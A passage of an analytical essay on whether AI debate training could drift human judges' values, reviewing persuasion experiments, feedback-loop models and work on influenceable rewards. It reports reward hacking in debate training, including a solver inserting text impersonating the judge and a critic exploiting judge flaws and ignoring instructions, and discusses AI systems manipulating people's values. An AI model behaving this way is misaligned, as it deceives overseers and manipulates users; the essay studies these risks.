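In their first study, 124 people answered 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed all 20 with one of the two versions, chosen at random, and answered each again after discussing it. Each person had about 49 exchanges with the AI on average. Two weeks after these discussions, they answered the dilemmas alone again.

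The researchers wanted to measure the two kinds of moral reasoning separately. In ten of the dilemmas, breaking a moral rule would produce the better outcome, so the two theories conflict. In the other ten, the harm does too little good to be worth it, so both theories reject it. If a person rejects the harm in a fraction *c* of the dilemmas where the theories agree and a fraction *i* of those where they conflict, the standard formulas are

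U = c − i and D = i / (1 − U),

where *U* is her utilitarian inclination and *D* her deontological one. Someone who rejects the harm in nine of the ten dilemmas where the theories agree and five of the ten where they conflict has a *U* of 0.4 and a *D* of 0.83.

Among people who talked to the deontological version, deontological inclination rose from −0.23 to 0.60 on a standardised scale and was still 0.37 two weeks later, so they kept 72% of the change. Among those who talked to the utilitarian version, utilitarian inclination rose from −0.24 to 0.60 and was 0.44 two weeks later, so they kept 81%. The difference between the two groups shrank over the two weeks, with *d* falling from 0.90 to 0.53 for deontological inclination and from 0.98 to 0.73 for utilitarian inclination.

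This first study had no group that answered the dilemmas without AI, but its two groups were randomly assigned, so the difference between them shows that the AI had an effect. A second study, with 274 Americans, added a group without AI. Compared with that group, the deontological version raised deontological inclination (*d* = 0.77) and the utilitarian version raised utilitarian inclination (*d* = 0.67).

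Participants in the second study also rated 11 proposed policies that they had not discussed with the AI. Lyu and colleagues estimate that the deontological version, by making people more deontological, reduced agreement with ten of the policies. The estimated reduction for legal euthanasia was 0.22 points on a seven-point scale. The utilitarian version had no significant effect of this kind on any policy. Lyu and colleagues calculated these effects by multiplying the AI's effect on people's inclinations by the association between those inclinations and their policy views. Random assignment supports the claim that the AI changed people's inclinations, but not the claim that those inclinations changed their policy views. Religious people, for instance, might be more deontological and also oppose euthanasia for other reasons.

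### A conversation that recommended nothing

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) measured how 200 US adults rank their values, which neither of the experiments above did. Each participant read three real dilemmas. In one, someone had to decide whether to take a better-paid job in another city, although their partner preferred to stay. After each dilemma, participants wrote advice and then completed a different part of a standard values questionnaire.

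Participants handled the first and third dilemmas without AI. For the second, 150 of them discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes before writing their advice. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations instead. The researchers instructed the chatbots to help people think without recommending anything or arguing for any value.

The questionnaire describes people who care about various things and asks how similar the reader is to each of them, from 1 to 6. The researchers subtracted each participant's average answer, so that only the relative importance of her values counted. They then calculated

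personal focus = (4O + 3E)/7 − (C + T)/2,

where *O* is openness to change, *E* is self-enhancement (success and power), *C* is conservation (tradition and security) and *T* is self-transcendence (concern for others). The numbers 4 and 3 reflect how many questions measured openness and self-enhancement.

People who talked to a chatbot shifted towards personal focus by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than people who only read the summary (*d* = 0.37 to 0.51). They shifted mainly because they gave more importance to success and power, while their unadjusted ratings of concern for others hardly changed. After the third dilemma, which took about six minutes, the difference between the chatbot groups and the comparison group was close to zero. About a third of this narrowing came from the comparison group moving slightly towards personal focus, and the rest from the chatbot groups moving back.

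The conversation also took almost four minutes longer than reading the summary, so the extra time spent thinking about the dilemma may have caused some of the shift. Even so, the experiment suggests that a balanced discussion can change people's values, since all three chatbots moved people in the same direction without taking sides.

### Why one change faded and the others lasted

Time alone can't explain the different results, because the shift that faded did so within minutes. The experiments probably measured different things. Teng and Lyu and their colleagues asked people about the same cases those people had discussed. Someone who decided two weeks ago that the manager's favouritism was understandable may remember that conclusion and repeat it, even if her values haven't changed. Rahman, Sadek and Desai changed both the dilemma and the questions each time, so participants had no earlier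 answer to repeat.

Lyu and colleagues' participants also received more persuasion. They heard one moral theory applied to 20 dilemmas, whereas the people who ranked their values had a single conversation with a chatbot that took no side. Repeated arguments for the same theory may have longer-lasting effects. Values also don't always return to normal within minutes. Rahman, Sadek and Desai cite an earlier experiment in which a 30-minute exercise designed to make people value helping others still had detectable effects four weeks later.

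To find out which explanation is right, researchers could repeat Lyu and colleagues' experiment and add a values questionnaire and new dilemmas to the follow-up. The evidence so far suggests that AI can change people's answers about particular cases for at least two weeks. It doesn't show that talking to AI lastingly changes how people rank their values, despite the title of Teng and colleagues' paper.

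A person's answer to a dilemma can change for reasons other than an argument. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* examines three papers that two philosophers had cited as evidence that reasoning changes people's moral opinions. All three were studies of the order in which people read the cases, and order alone can affect their judgments. Lyu and colleagues randomized the order of the dilemmas for each person, so order is unlikely to explain the difference between their groups. But a judge's answers could shift over a day of debates because of which cases came first.

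### How persuasive current systems are

The AI systems that argued for a moral position in these experiments are now old. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, tested newer ones, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

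The AI systems changed people's ratings by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They had chosen the issues and were paid to research them for about eight hours. In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

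Much of AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. The AI systems averaged 294 words per reply and the human debaters 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI systems write at human length and speed, they did no better than debaters who had trained against them. Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate. Participants were very poor at noticing when a partner was making things up.

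Short turns would reduce this advantage in an AI debate. Debaters in Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiments, for example, had at most 100 words per turn. But the slowed-down AI systems still changed people's ratings by almost 10 points more than a neutral chat did. The developer may also be training the debaters to be as persuasive as possible.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. A single conversation with a current system can therefore have a large effect that mostly disappears within a year. Support for a policy can change because of new facts as well as new values, so these results don't show how much of the change was moral.

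### One voice or two

Nearly all these participants talked to a single AI system, whereas a debate judge hears two that disagree. Their influence might cancel out, because each debater pushes the judge in the opposite direction and exposes the other's tricks, so the judge ends up roughly where she started. The COVID-19 experiment gives this some support, because judges changed their answers less often after debates than after consultancies. Biased assimilation might also lead a judge with strong views to dismiss arguments against those views.

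People seem to soften their views when they hear the other side from an AI. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), participants who defended their political opinion against an AI that held the opposite one became less extreme than people who wrote an essay without AI (*d* = 0.43). They also thought better of people who disagreed with them. But participants were arguing, not judging, and the AI presented only one side. Becoming less extreme is also still a change, and if every judge on a panel changed in this way, the panel would lose some of the disagreement it was supposed to represent.

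The two sides of a debate may not influence the judge equally. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* found that the second debater had an advantage when the debaters took turns, although the judge in that experiment was an AI model. If human judges have a similar bias, alternating which side goes second would keep it from always favouring the same side, but one side may also have more persuasive arguments.

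A more serious problem is that debaters can disagree about the answer while appealing to the same values. Suppose debater A says that the ban would spare millions of hens from suffering, and B says that it would make food too expensive for poor families. Both are arguing about consequences, and neither mentions tradition or what a state may do to its citizens. After 500 debates like this, a judge who voted for each side equally often might still have come to think of morality mainly in terms of consequences. Lyu and colleagues' utilitarian AI had that kind of effect after only 20 dilemmas. The chatbots that recommended nothing also shifted people's priorities, so this can happen even without an argument for one answer.

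Direct evidence about such effects is scarce. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) describes a gap in research on what happens when chatbots consistently oppose people's views, reinforce those views, or balance the two. Even a study of balanced chatbots would leave out the effect of having to choose a winner, as a debate judge must. Choosing might make her more committed to the winner's values or make her examine both sides more critically.

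### Hundreds of debates

Whether small changes add up depends on how much of each one is left when the next debate begins. Suppose every debate moves *s* = 0.02 of the second judge's weight from tradition to suffering, and a fraction *r* of the accumulated shift survives until the next debate. After many debates, her total shift approaches

s / (1 − r).

If none of the shift survives from one debate to the next (*r* = 0), it never exceeds 0.02. If half survives, the shift approaches 0.04, and if 90% survives, it approaches 0.20. She needs a shift of about 0.11 to vote for the ban, so her verdict will eventually change if more than about 81% survives.

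Now suppose each debate is equally likely to push her towards suffering or towards tradition. Her expected shift is then zero, but her actual shift will typically be around

s / √(1 − r²),

or 0.046 if 90% survives. Some judges will have moved towards suffering and others towards tradition, so the average of a large panel may stay the same while its members drift apart. Cancellation therefore works better for the panel than for any one judge.

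Nobody knows what *r* is for judges. The shift towards personal focus had almost disappeared by the next task, which suggests a value near zero. But Lyu and colleagues' participants kept over 70% of the change in their dilemma answers for two weeks, so nearly all of it would have survived an hour. The size of each push may also change as a judge hears more debates. A judge who has heard the same argument about hens 50 times may find it boring or start to treat it as common sense. Hackenburg and colleagues say future work should test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects.

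Several research groups have followed people through repeated conversations with AI, though none of these projects is close to judging moral debates:

- *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports trials with 3,534 people, some of whom used AI that encouraged a personal relationship. After four weeks, their beliefs about whether AI is conscious had shifted.
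- *Talk2AI* (2026) introduced a dataset in which people discussed the same topic with an AI model for four weeks. The topics were climate change, anxiety about maths and health misinformation.
- *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) includes a trial in which people sought personal advice from flattering, challenging or neutral AI in 12 sessions over three weeks. It had 1,400 participants and a group that used no AI, but its main measures concerned their relationships with AI and other people, not their values.

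These trials show that researchers can keep large groups talking to AI for weeks, and that people's beliefs can change over that time. They don't show whether hearing two sides would have prevented the change.

The participants in the main experiments were also young adults recruited through a university or people who take online surveys, not professional judges. A professional might learn to recognise persuasive tricks, but the finding that AI conversations built no lasting skill at spotting misinformation suggests that practice alone may not be enough. Judges in ordinary courts hear two sides for years, but their values may also change for many other reasons, such as age and political events. Separating these causes is hard because nobody can randomly assign similar people to spend twenty years working as judges or doing something else.

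### The study that is missing

None of these experiments measured human judges' values before and after months of judging two-sided AI debates on moral questions. A study could do this by randomly assigning new judges to three groups: one judging moral debates, one judging the same number of factual debates, and one hearing one-sided consultancies on the same moral questions. The factual-debate group would show how much judges' values change over those months without moral debates, including any change from spending so much time with AI. The consultancy group would show whether having a second debater makes a difference.

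The judges would complete a values questionnaire at the start, every month, and a few months after they stopped judging, with different but equivalent questions each time. They would also answer dilemmas that had never come up in a debate, and factual questions, such as how much hens suffer. If their values changed, the researchers could then ask separately whether the judges had good reasons for the change.

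Such a study would need to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d*, researchers need roughly 16/d² people in each group, if they compare the groups once at the end. For a small effect of 0.2, that is 400 per group, or 1,200 judges across three groups. Most psychology researchers couldn't afford to pay that many people for months, but a developer might already be hiring thousands of people to judge debates. It could run most of the study by assigning them to groups at random and giving them the questionnaires.

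## How training can come to reflect values the debaters helped create

If judging debates changes a judge's values, her later verdicts will change too, and those verdicts train the debaters. Suppose the judge who gives tradition 0.4 of her weight decides hundreds of debates about farming. Arguments about traditional family farms work well on her, so training makes the debaters use them more. She then reads more of these arguments, and after some months she may give tradition 0.5 of her weight. Training then rewards arguments about family farms even more. By the end, the system has learned a view of farming that she holds partly because earlier versions kept showing it to her.

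Even if no debater plans it, the feedback loop continues as long as debaters are rewarded based on the judge's verdicts, their arguments have some lasting effect on her values, and she keeps judging.

### A small lean that grows

An invented example shows how far the loop could magnify a small difference. Suppose a judge hears a series of debates in which one side appeals to suffering and the other to tradition. Let *x* be her leaning, from 0 (entirely towards tradition) to 1 (entirely towards suffering). She votes for the suffering side whenever *x* is above 0.5. After each debate, her leaning moves 5% of the way towards the side that won:

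x_new = x + 0.05(1 − x) if the suffering side won, and x_new = 0.95x if it lost.

A judge who starts at 0.52 votes for the suffering side, moves to 0.544 and votes for it again. Each vote moves her 5% of the remaining distance to 1, so after 20 debates she is at 1 − 0.48 × 0.95²⁰, or about 0.83. A judge who starts at 0.48 votes for the other side each time and falls to 0.48 × 0.95²⁰, or about 0.17. The gap between them grows from 0.04 to 0.66, although they may have read equally good arguments for both sides.

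The example assumes that she always votes with her leaning, that every verdict moves her towards the winner, that the shifts are permanent, and that all 20 debates involve the same conflict of values. Each assumption is doubtful, and nobody has tested whether picking a winner moves debate judges towards the side they picked.

The result changes if her vote is partly random. Suppose *x* is the probability that she votes for the suffering side. Her expected shift is then

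0.05[x(1 − x) − (1 − x)x] = 0,

so the average leaning of a large group of such judges stays at 0.52. But each judge still moves towards whichever side she happened to pick, and they gradually separate. If they all start at 0.52, judge dependence after *n* debates is

2 × 0.52 × 0.48 × [1 − (1 − 0.05²)ⁿ].

That is 0 at the start, 0.02 after 20 debates and 0.46 after 1,000, which is roughly how many debates Irving and Askell expected each judge to decide. The maximum is 0.5, so by then nearly every judge would firmly support one side.

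Forgetting weakens the loop. In the version without randomness, the judge who started at 0.52 would settle at about 0.67 if a tenth of her total shift wore off before each new debate, and at about 0.54 if half did. The loop disappears if the whole shift wears off before the next debate, or if a verdict is as likely to move her towards the loser as towards the winner.

Telling judges how their panel voted could create a different problem, because the panel could become more unanimous without hearing any better arguments. If the suffering side keeps winning the panel's vote and every judge moves towards the winning side, even the judge who started at 0.48 reaches 0.81 after 20 debates.

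### Training with a judge that cannot change

A developer can avoid this loop by using an AI judge and never updating it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class this way on competition-style mathematics problems. One copy, the solver, wrote a solution, and another, the critic, argued that it was wrong. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether the solver's final answer was correct.

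The researchers asked the judge for eight separate verdicts on each debate. The solver's reward was the fraction of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining fraction, apart from penalties for breaking the format or the word limit. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the solver, it earned 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25. They trained the same model on both rewards. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to check the results.

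One experiment compared debate with training in which the judge read the solution alone. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver learned to insert comments impersonating the judge, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

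With a critic, the judge's verdicts kept matching the truth for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when an answer key supplied the reward, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between them. The gain of two percentage points is small, and Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

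This judge's parameters stayed fixed throughout the debates and it did not remember earlier ones, so the debaters could fool it without changing it. When its verdicts became less accurate, the cause had to be something the debaters wrote. With human judges, a rise in the solver's reward could also mean that the judges had changed.

Freezing the judge doesn't prevent judge hacking. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect, in a blog post about the experiment titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that strong training against any fixed source of reward will teach a model to exploit that source's flaws unless the developer adds something to prevent it. Adding a critic helped, but the critic then learned to exploit other flaws in the judge. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote at great length and won almost every debate. Even with a limit, it wrote in bold type and capitals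 that solutions contained catastrophic errors.

The critic also ignored its instructions when they conflicted with its reward. In one version, Kenton and colleagues told it to confirm correct solutions and criticise only serious flaws, but it ended up as adversarial and pedantic as a critic told to make the strongest case against the solver. An instruction not to influence the judge's values would probably fail in the same way if influencing them helped debaters win.

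None of this shows what would happen in debates about factory farming. Kenton and colleagues warn that an AI judge may find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones when the question has no objectively true answer.

### How people get back into the loop

Brown-Cohen and Kenton don't expect people to judge most debates, partly because a single attempt at a long task can use millions of tokens (pieces of text about the size of a short word). They want people to design the rules, audit the results and revise the procedure. Auditors still have to read debates, though, and if their values change, they may later approve different rules. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out that human judgements enter at every stage of training, from choosing data to overseeing the finished system.

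A judge model that predicts human verdicts can also carry changes in people's values into the debaters' training. If a developer trains the model once and then freezes it, its predictions will keep reflecting the values those people had at the time. If she retrains it every month on new verdicts, it will pick up later changes in the judges' values, including those the debaters caused. Debaters can then practise against the updated model millions of times before people read the next batch of debates.

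Judges' values could also shift from one generation of AI systems to the next. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect developers to use current AI systems to supply rewards for the next generation. Even if each judge stays frozen during the training run it judges, a system trained on its verdicts could become the next judge and hold different values.

The critic's behaviour would also matter more with human judges. After training, Brown-Cohen and Kenton keep only the solver's ability to give a first answer, so they mostly don't care what the critic says, even if it lies, as long as the solver improves. With a frozen judge, the critic's statements have no further effect after the verdict, but a human judge who has read 500 of them may still be thinking about them after the developer discards the transcripts.

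### When the target of training can move

In a workshop proposal, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues criticise current methods for optimising AI behaviour against "a fixed (if fuzzy) human target". They argue that values depend on context, differ between people and cultures, and evolve. They also ask how interacting with AI changes values, but don't test an answer. Their criticism applies much more to euthanasia than to the mathematics problems, whose answers don't depend on what anyone thinks. But letting the target change is also risky, because a system might earn more reward by changing people's values than by acting in line with them.

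*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the most detailed analysis of this problem. In the usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning, a system takes actions, each action changes the state of the world, and one fixed function *R* scores every step. Carroll and colleagues add the person's state of mind, θ, which the system's actions can also change. Each θ has its own scoring function, R_θ, so a person can give the same action a low score before the system influences them and a high score afterwards. θ includes beliefs and moods as well as values, so a change in θ isn't always value drift.

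Their main example is Bob, who uses an AI system that can show him conspiracy theories. In his natural state, Bob scores a step at 10 if the system leaves him alone and −100 if it shows him conspiracy theories. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores a step at 100 if the system shows him conspiracy theories and −100 if it leaves him alone. If the system stops showing them to him, he returns to his natural state.

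What the system should do depends on which Bob gives the scores. Over three steps, starting with Bob in his natural state, the totals are:

| Whose scores count | System never shows the content | System always shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start (initial reward) | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 |
| Bob as he is at each step (real-time reward) | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
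| Bob as he is at the end (final reward) | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 |

A system that maximises Bob's real-time reward will accept one terrible score if it leads to better ones later, and one that maximises his final reward gives his original objection no weight. Only a system that maximises his initial reward protects him here.

We can't tell from the scores alone whether changing someone is wrong. Carroll and colleagues give another example with exactly the same structure. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes the nudges while she is tired but approves of them once she has more energy. Many people would protect Bob from the change but be less sure about protecting Diana, and a rule based only on the scores can't make that distinction.

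Carroll and colleagues wrote about assistants, chatbots and recommendation systems, so applying their objectives to debate takes some interpretation. A developer who collects verdicts once and trains a permanent judge model on them is using something like initial reward. Continuing to reward debaters according to what human judges think each month is closer to real-time reward. Within a single debate, however, the judge votes after reading the arguments, which resembles final reward. Carroll and colleagues make a similar comparison for ordinary training on human ratings, where people score an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. Debate differs in that an opponent is also trying to influence the judge.

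### How initial values become locked in

Optimizing initial reward protected Bob because he started in his natural state. If he had already been a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, the best policy by his initial scores would have kept showing him conspiracy content. Even if he recovered, the system would make him a conspiracy theorist again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

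Relearning Bob's preferences from time to time may not help, because if the system has kept him in that state, he will ask to stay there. A similar problem could arise in debate. Suppose a developer fits a judge model to verdicts from people who give animals almost no moral weight. A system trained with that judge model then argues persuasively for their view, and some of the people who read its answers become next year's judges. Their verdicts may seem to confirm the first judge model, even though the system helped produce them.

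A system that scores outcomes by a person's initial values can also change that person. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. The system pushes him to become one. He then hates the life, but the system keeps encouraging him because it still scores outcomes by his original values. Similarly, a judge might want to become an expert on animal welfare and volunteer for thousands of debates about it. A system that served her original wish would keep sending her debates even if they had made her cynical about the subject.

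### Five other ways to choose whose values count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table below gives the five not yet described. Its last column applies each of them to debate judges, which their paper does not do.

| Objective | How it scores the system | Main problem | A version for debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts | By the states the person would have reached without the system | It rules out help in improving on those states, and can still push people in harmful directions | Use the values judges would have developed if they had never read AI debates |
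| Constrained real-time | By the person's current state, but the system must not alter how that state develops | Doing nothing is often the only option | Reject any debate that would change the judge's values |
| Myopic | By the person's current state, counting only the next step | Some harmful influence pays immediately | Reward each verdict separately |
| Privileged | By one state chosen as the correct one | Someone has to choose it | Ask what the judge would decide if she were calm and fully informed |
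| ParetoUD | By every state the person could reach: each must find the result at least as good as doing nothing | Doing nothing is often the only option | Change judges only in ways that they would approve of both before and after |

ParetoUD also requires that no other acceptable policy is better for one state of mind without being worse for another. It works well for Taylor, who can't choose between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the future cook and the future teacher all agree that remaining stuck would be worst, so the system may encourage either career. For Bob, it permits only leaving him alone. Similarly, a judge might be glad to learn how to spot a false statistic, both before and after she learns. But if she gives tradition a lot of weight, she may not want a debate to make her care less about it, even if she would be glad afterwards.

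Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical, and that there may be no single correct objective when preferences change. Their examples are deliberately simple and assume that the designer knows how the system's actions affect people. The examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people often manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences should count.

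### Why short horizons don't remove every incentive

Bob's system would not influence him if it planned only two steps ahead, because showing him the content would give a total real-time reward of −100 + 100 = 0, compared with 20 for doing nothing. At three steps, influencing him gives the higher total. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where a person has two possible states of mind and influence is irreversible and certain in its effects. If the average long-run reward is higher after influencing the person than it could be otherwise, a system that maximises real-time reward will influence them once its horizon is long enough.

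A shorter horizon can also rule out some kinds of influence, since a system that plans for one conversation can't learn a strategy that takes ten. But it can still reward clickbait, which earns a click straight away even if the reader later stops trusting the site. YouTube tried longer horizons partly to reduce clickbait. Shortening the horizon to prevent slow manipulation may therefore encourage quick tricks, and lengthening it to discourage those tricks may make slow manipulation more likely.

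Debate training normally has a short horizon, because the reward depends on one verdict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) distinguishes incentives that exist from those a learner can discover. For example, a recommendation system might score better if its least predictable users left, but it won't learn to drive them away if it doesn't account for its effect on who uses the service. Similarly, a debater could benefit next month from a change in a judge's values without learning to cause that change.

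Carroll and colleagues show how developers can undo this protection by accident. A video service that always picks the video with the longest predicted viewing session makes one choice at a time. But if its developers keep retraining the predictions on data from the latest version, and the predictions are accurate enough, its choices will converge on those of a long-term planner. A debate developer might introduce a longer horizon by keeping whichever version of a debater wins most often over a month. Some of those wins would come from judges whose values that version had already changed.

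### Does a zero-sum contest protect the judge?

One might reply that debate gives nobody a reason to change the judge's values. A recommendation system gets more clicks if it turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, but in a debate the two debaters' rewards add up to 1 whatever the judge believes. A model that plays both sides equally often averages one half per side both before and after the judge changes. Since changing her doesn't raise the model's average reward, Carroll and colleagues' proof doesn't show that the model has a reason to influence her.

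That is a good reply to the fear that debaters will cooperate over many months to shape their judges. It is less convincing for a debater that always defends the same side, or for versions of a debater that compete with each other over a month, because a lasting change in the judge could help one of them win more often. The reply shows that debaters have no reason at all to change the judge's values only if we also assume that they are rewarded only for the current verdict, that their opposing influences on the judge cancel out, and that no effect of one debate carries over to later ones.

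Even when debaters are rewarded only for the present verdict, one can gain by changing the judge's values before she votes. The judge who gives tradition 0.4 of her weight will vote for the factory-farming ban if debater A can move about 0.11 of that weight to suffering during the debate. A benefits whether or not the change lasts after the vote. B has an equally strong reason to resist, but that leaves the two debaters competing over the judge's values.

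The two pulls cancel only if they are equally strong and point in opposite directions. Kenton and colleagues' critic had an advantage because it saw the solution before replying, and it used this to dominate the game until the researchers limited its length. Nor are they always opposite, since both debaters may appeal to consequences, and the contest itself can make them do so. Suppose each could appeal to tradition instead, and A's chances of winning are as follows (invented numbers):

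| | B appeals to consequences | B appeals to tradition |
|---|---|---|
| A appeals to consequences | 50% | 60% |
| A appeals to tradition | 40% | 50% |

Each debater does better by appealing to consequences, whatever the other does, so both do it and each wins half the time. Their rewards are equal, but both push the judge in the same direction. Kenton and colleagues saw both sides adopt the same tactic when they weakened the judge and let the solver reply to the critic. The critic used bold type and capitals for emphasis, and the solver answered with more of the same.

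Kenton and colleagues note that win rates can stay stable while both players change their strategies, so they also matched each player against earlier and later versions of its opponent. With human judges, a steady 50% win rate could also hide a change in the judge's values.

The assumption that nothing carries over from one debate to the next is true of a frozen model that starts afresh each time. For human judges, it depends on how long the effects last. Experiments on conversations with AI have found some changes that faded within minutes and others that lasted for weeks. If effects do carry over, the zero-sum rule does not prevent this, because it limits only the debaters' rewards.

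### Drift that pays and drift that doesn't

A debater's reward encourages drift if the debater would have received less reward had its arguments left the judge's values unchanged. If A wins only because it made the judge care more about suffering before she voted, the reward encourages that change. If both debaters describe hens so often that she gradually comes to care about them, but every verdict would have been the same without that change, the change is a side effect.

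Some researchers say a system has an incentive to influence people only when it gains through the influence itself. Carroll and colleagues use a broader definition, which covers any case where every best policy changes how the person develops, including by accident. They note that earlier work often assumed accidental changes are less harmful, but they doubt this holds in many real settings. Calling a side effect an incentive could make it sound deliberate, but the narrower definition could make a developer think she had solved the problem once the debaters stopped trying to change the judge.

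The two kinds of drift probably need different treatment. A developer can reduce the first by changing what debaters are rewarded for, for instance by not selecting them for their wins over several months. That does little to stop a judge's values from changing simply because she has read a thousand transcripts.

Debaters can also come to benefit from a change in the judge's values that began as a side effect. Suppose debates have made the judge care more about hens, though no debater gained from the change. Arguments about hens now persuade her more, which is enough to start the loop. If the developer then retrains the judge model on her verdicts, the model will keep rewarding those arguments even if she later changes her mind or stops judging.

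## Telling moral learning from value drift, and limiting the drift

A judge whose view of factory farming changes over months of debates may have learned something. A developer who dismissed every judge whose views changed would lose the ones who learn most. Value drift is defined as change that comes from exposure to debates and not from reasons the judge would endorse, but the definition doesn't specify whether she must endorse them before or after the change.

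Suppose three judges voted against the factory-farming ban in January and vote for it in July. Ruth used to think that hens had very little mental life. She read good evidence to the contrary, checked it, and now gives animals more weight. Tom has judged 500 debates and can't name an argument that changed his mind. He grew tired of resisting the case for the ban, and now the ban seems obviously right to him. Mei used to vote against the ban because she thought a state shouldn't make its citizens pay for animal welfare. Debaters stopped raising this objection months ago because arguments about consequences win more often, and she no longer thinks of it.

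All three votes produce the same reward. These are the main tests that might separate learning from drift, with the likely result for each judge:

| Test | Ruth | Tom | Mei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her or his earlier self would endorse the change | Probably passes | Fails | Fails |
| The later self endorses it | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| It came through reasons and not pressure | Passes | Fails | Unclear |
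| It survives hearing the other side | Passes if the evidence holds up | Unclear | Fails if someone mentions the limits of the state |
| People with different starting points converge | Probably passes | May pass | May pass |

### Asking the judge before and after

A developer could ask judges in January which changes to their values they would accept. It is better to ask about the causes of a change than about its result. Ruth might say no if asked whether she wants to care more about hens, but yes if asked whether new evidence about hens' minds should influence her. Tom would hardly agree in advance to let fatigue decide his views, and Mei wouldn't agree to forget a principle she considers important.

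Relying on the earlier self gives a veto to someone who may be prejudiced. A slaveholder could have refused in advance to let the testimony of former slaves affect him. Even an open-minded judge may not know enough to decide in advance. In "Becoming a Vampire", the first chapter of *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences teach us things we can't learn in any other way and also change what we care about. Nobody can fully compare life before and after such an experience until they have had it. Working on a poultry farm might be like that for a judge, though reading a transcript about one probably isn't.

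Asking the judges afterward doesn't help much, because in July all three approve of their new views. Paul imagines that all your friends have become vampires and urge you to join them. She thinks it would be suspect to rely only on their testimony, because they now have the preferences of vampires. The Center for Humane Technology's *Do You Want To Become A Vampire?* (2021), a conversation with Paul, raises the same problem about social media, since becoming a user may change a person's preferences.

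In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) examine the legal version of this test, which is whether an intervention makes people better off by their own judgment. They conclude that the test gives no unique answer for life-changing experiences, because people might be happy whichever way they chose. Tom might have been just as content in July if 500 debates had worn him down toward the opposite view, so his contentment is not evidence for the ban.

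Later approval also has a practical weakness, because a person whose values have changed may no longer hold the values that would make them regret the change. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, and then for signs that this had happened, such as regret. They found such signs for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for actions in 0.018%, but none for value judgments. They warn that this doesn't rule out distorted value judgments.

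In a separate set of user feedback, conversations with a moderate or severe potential for distortion had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. People may also not notice attempts to influence them. Teng and colleagues' participants rated the persuasive and neutral chatbots about equally convincing, although only the persuasive ones had argued for a moral position. Tom's sincere statement in July that nobody had influenced him would therefore be weak evidence that nobody had.

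### When both selves are biased

A stricter rule would require both selves to approve the change, much like the ParetoUD objective of Carroll and colleagues. Ruth would pass, and Tom and Mei would fail. But if a judge's two selves disagree, each evaluates the change by its own values, so neither is neutral.

Paul's *Whose Preferences?* (2020) discusses a hard case of this kind. Mrs. Black states that she doesn't want life-prolonging treatment if she can no longer recognise her friends and family. She later develops dementia and can't recognise them, but she is content and wants the treatment. Paul argues that no higher-order preference of Mrs. Black's can settle the conflict, because the change affects her preferences at every level. There is what she preferred before and what she prefers now, but no fact about what she prefers that is independent of time.

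People sometimes foresee such a change and try to give their present values priority over their later ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* retells Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit a fortune. He fears that wealth will destroy his ideals, so he asks his wife to think of him as no longer existing if he loses those ideals. His older self might reply that the young man knew nothing about running an estate.

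The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes to combine the two points of view. On his account, as the encyclopedia describes it, a person should give weights to her past, present and future selves and choose whatever has the highest weighted value. Suppose Tom in January scores the ban at −10 compared with leaving the law alone, and Tom in July scores it at +6. With a weight *w* on the July score, the total is

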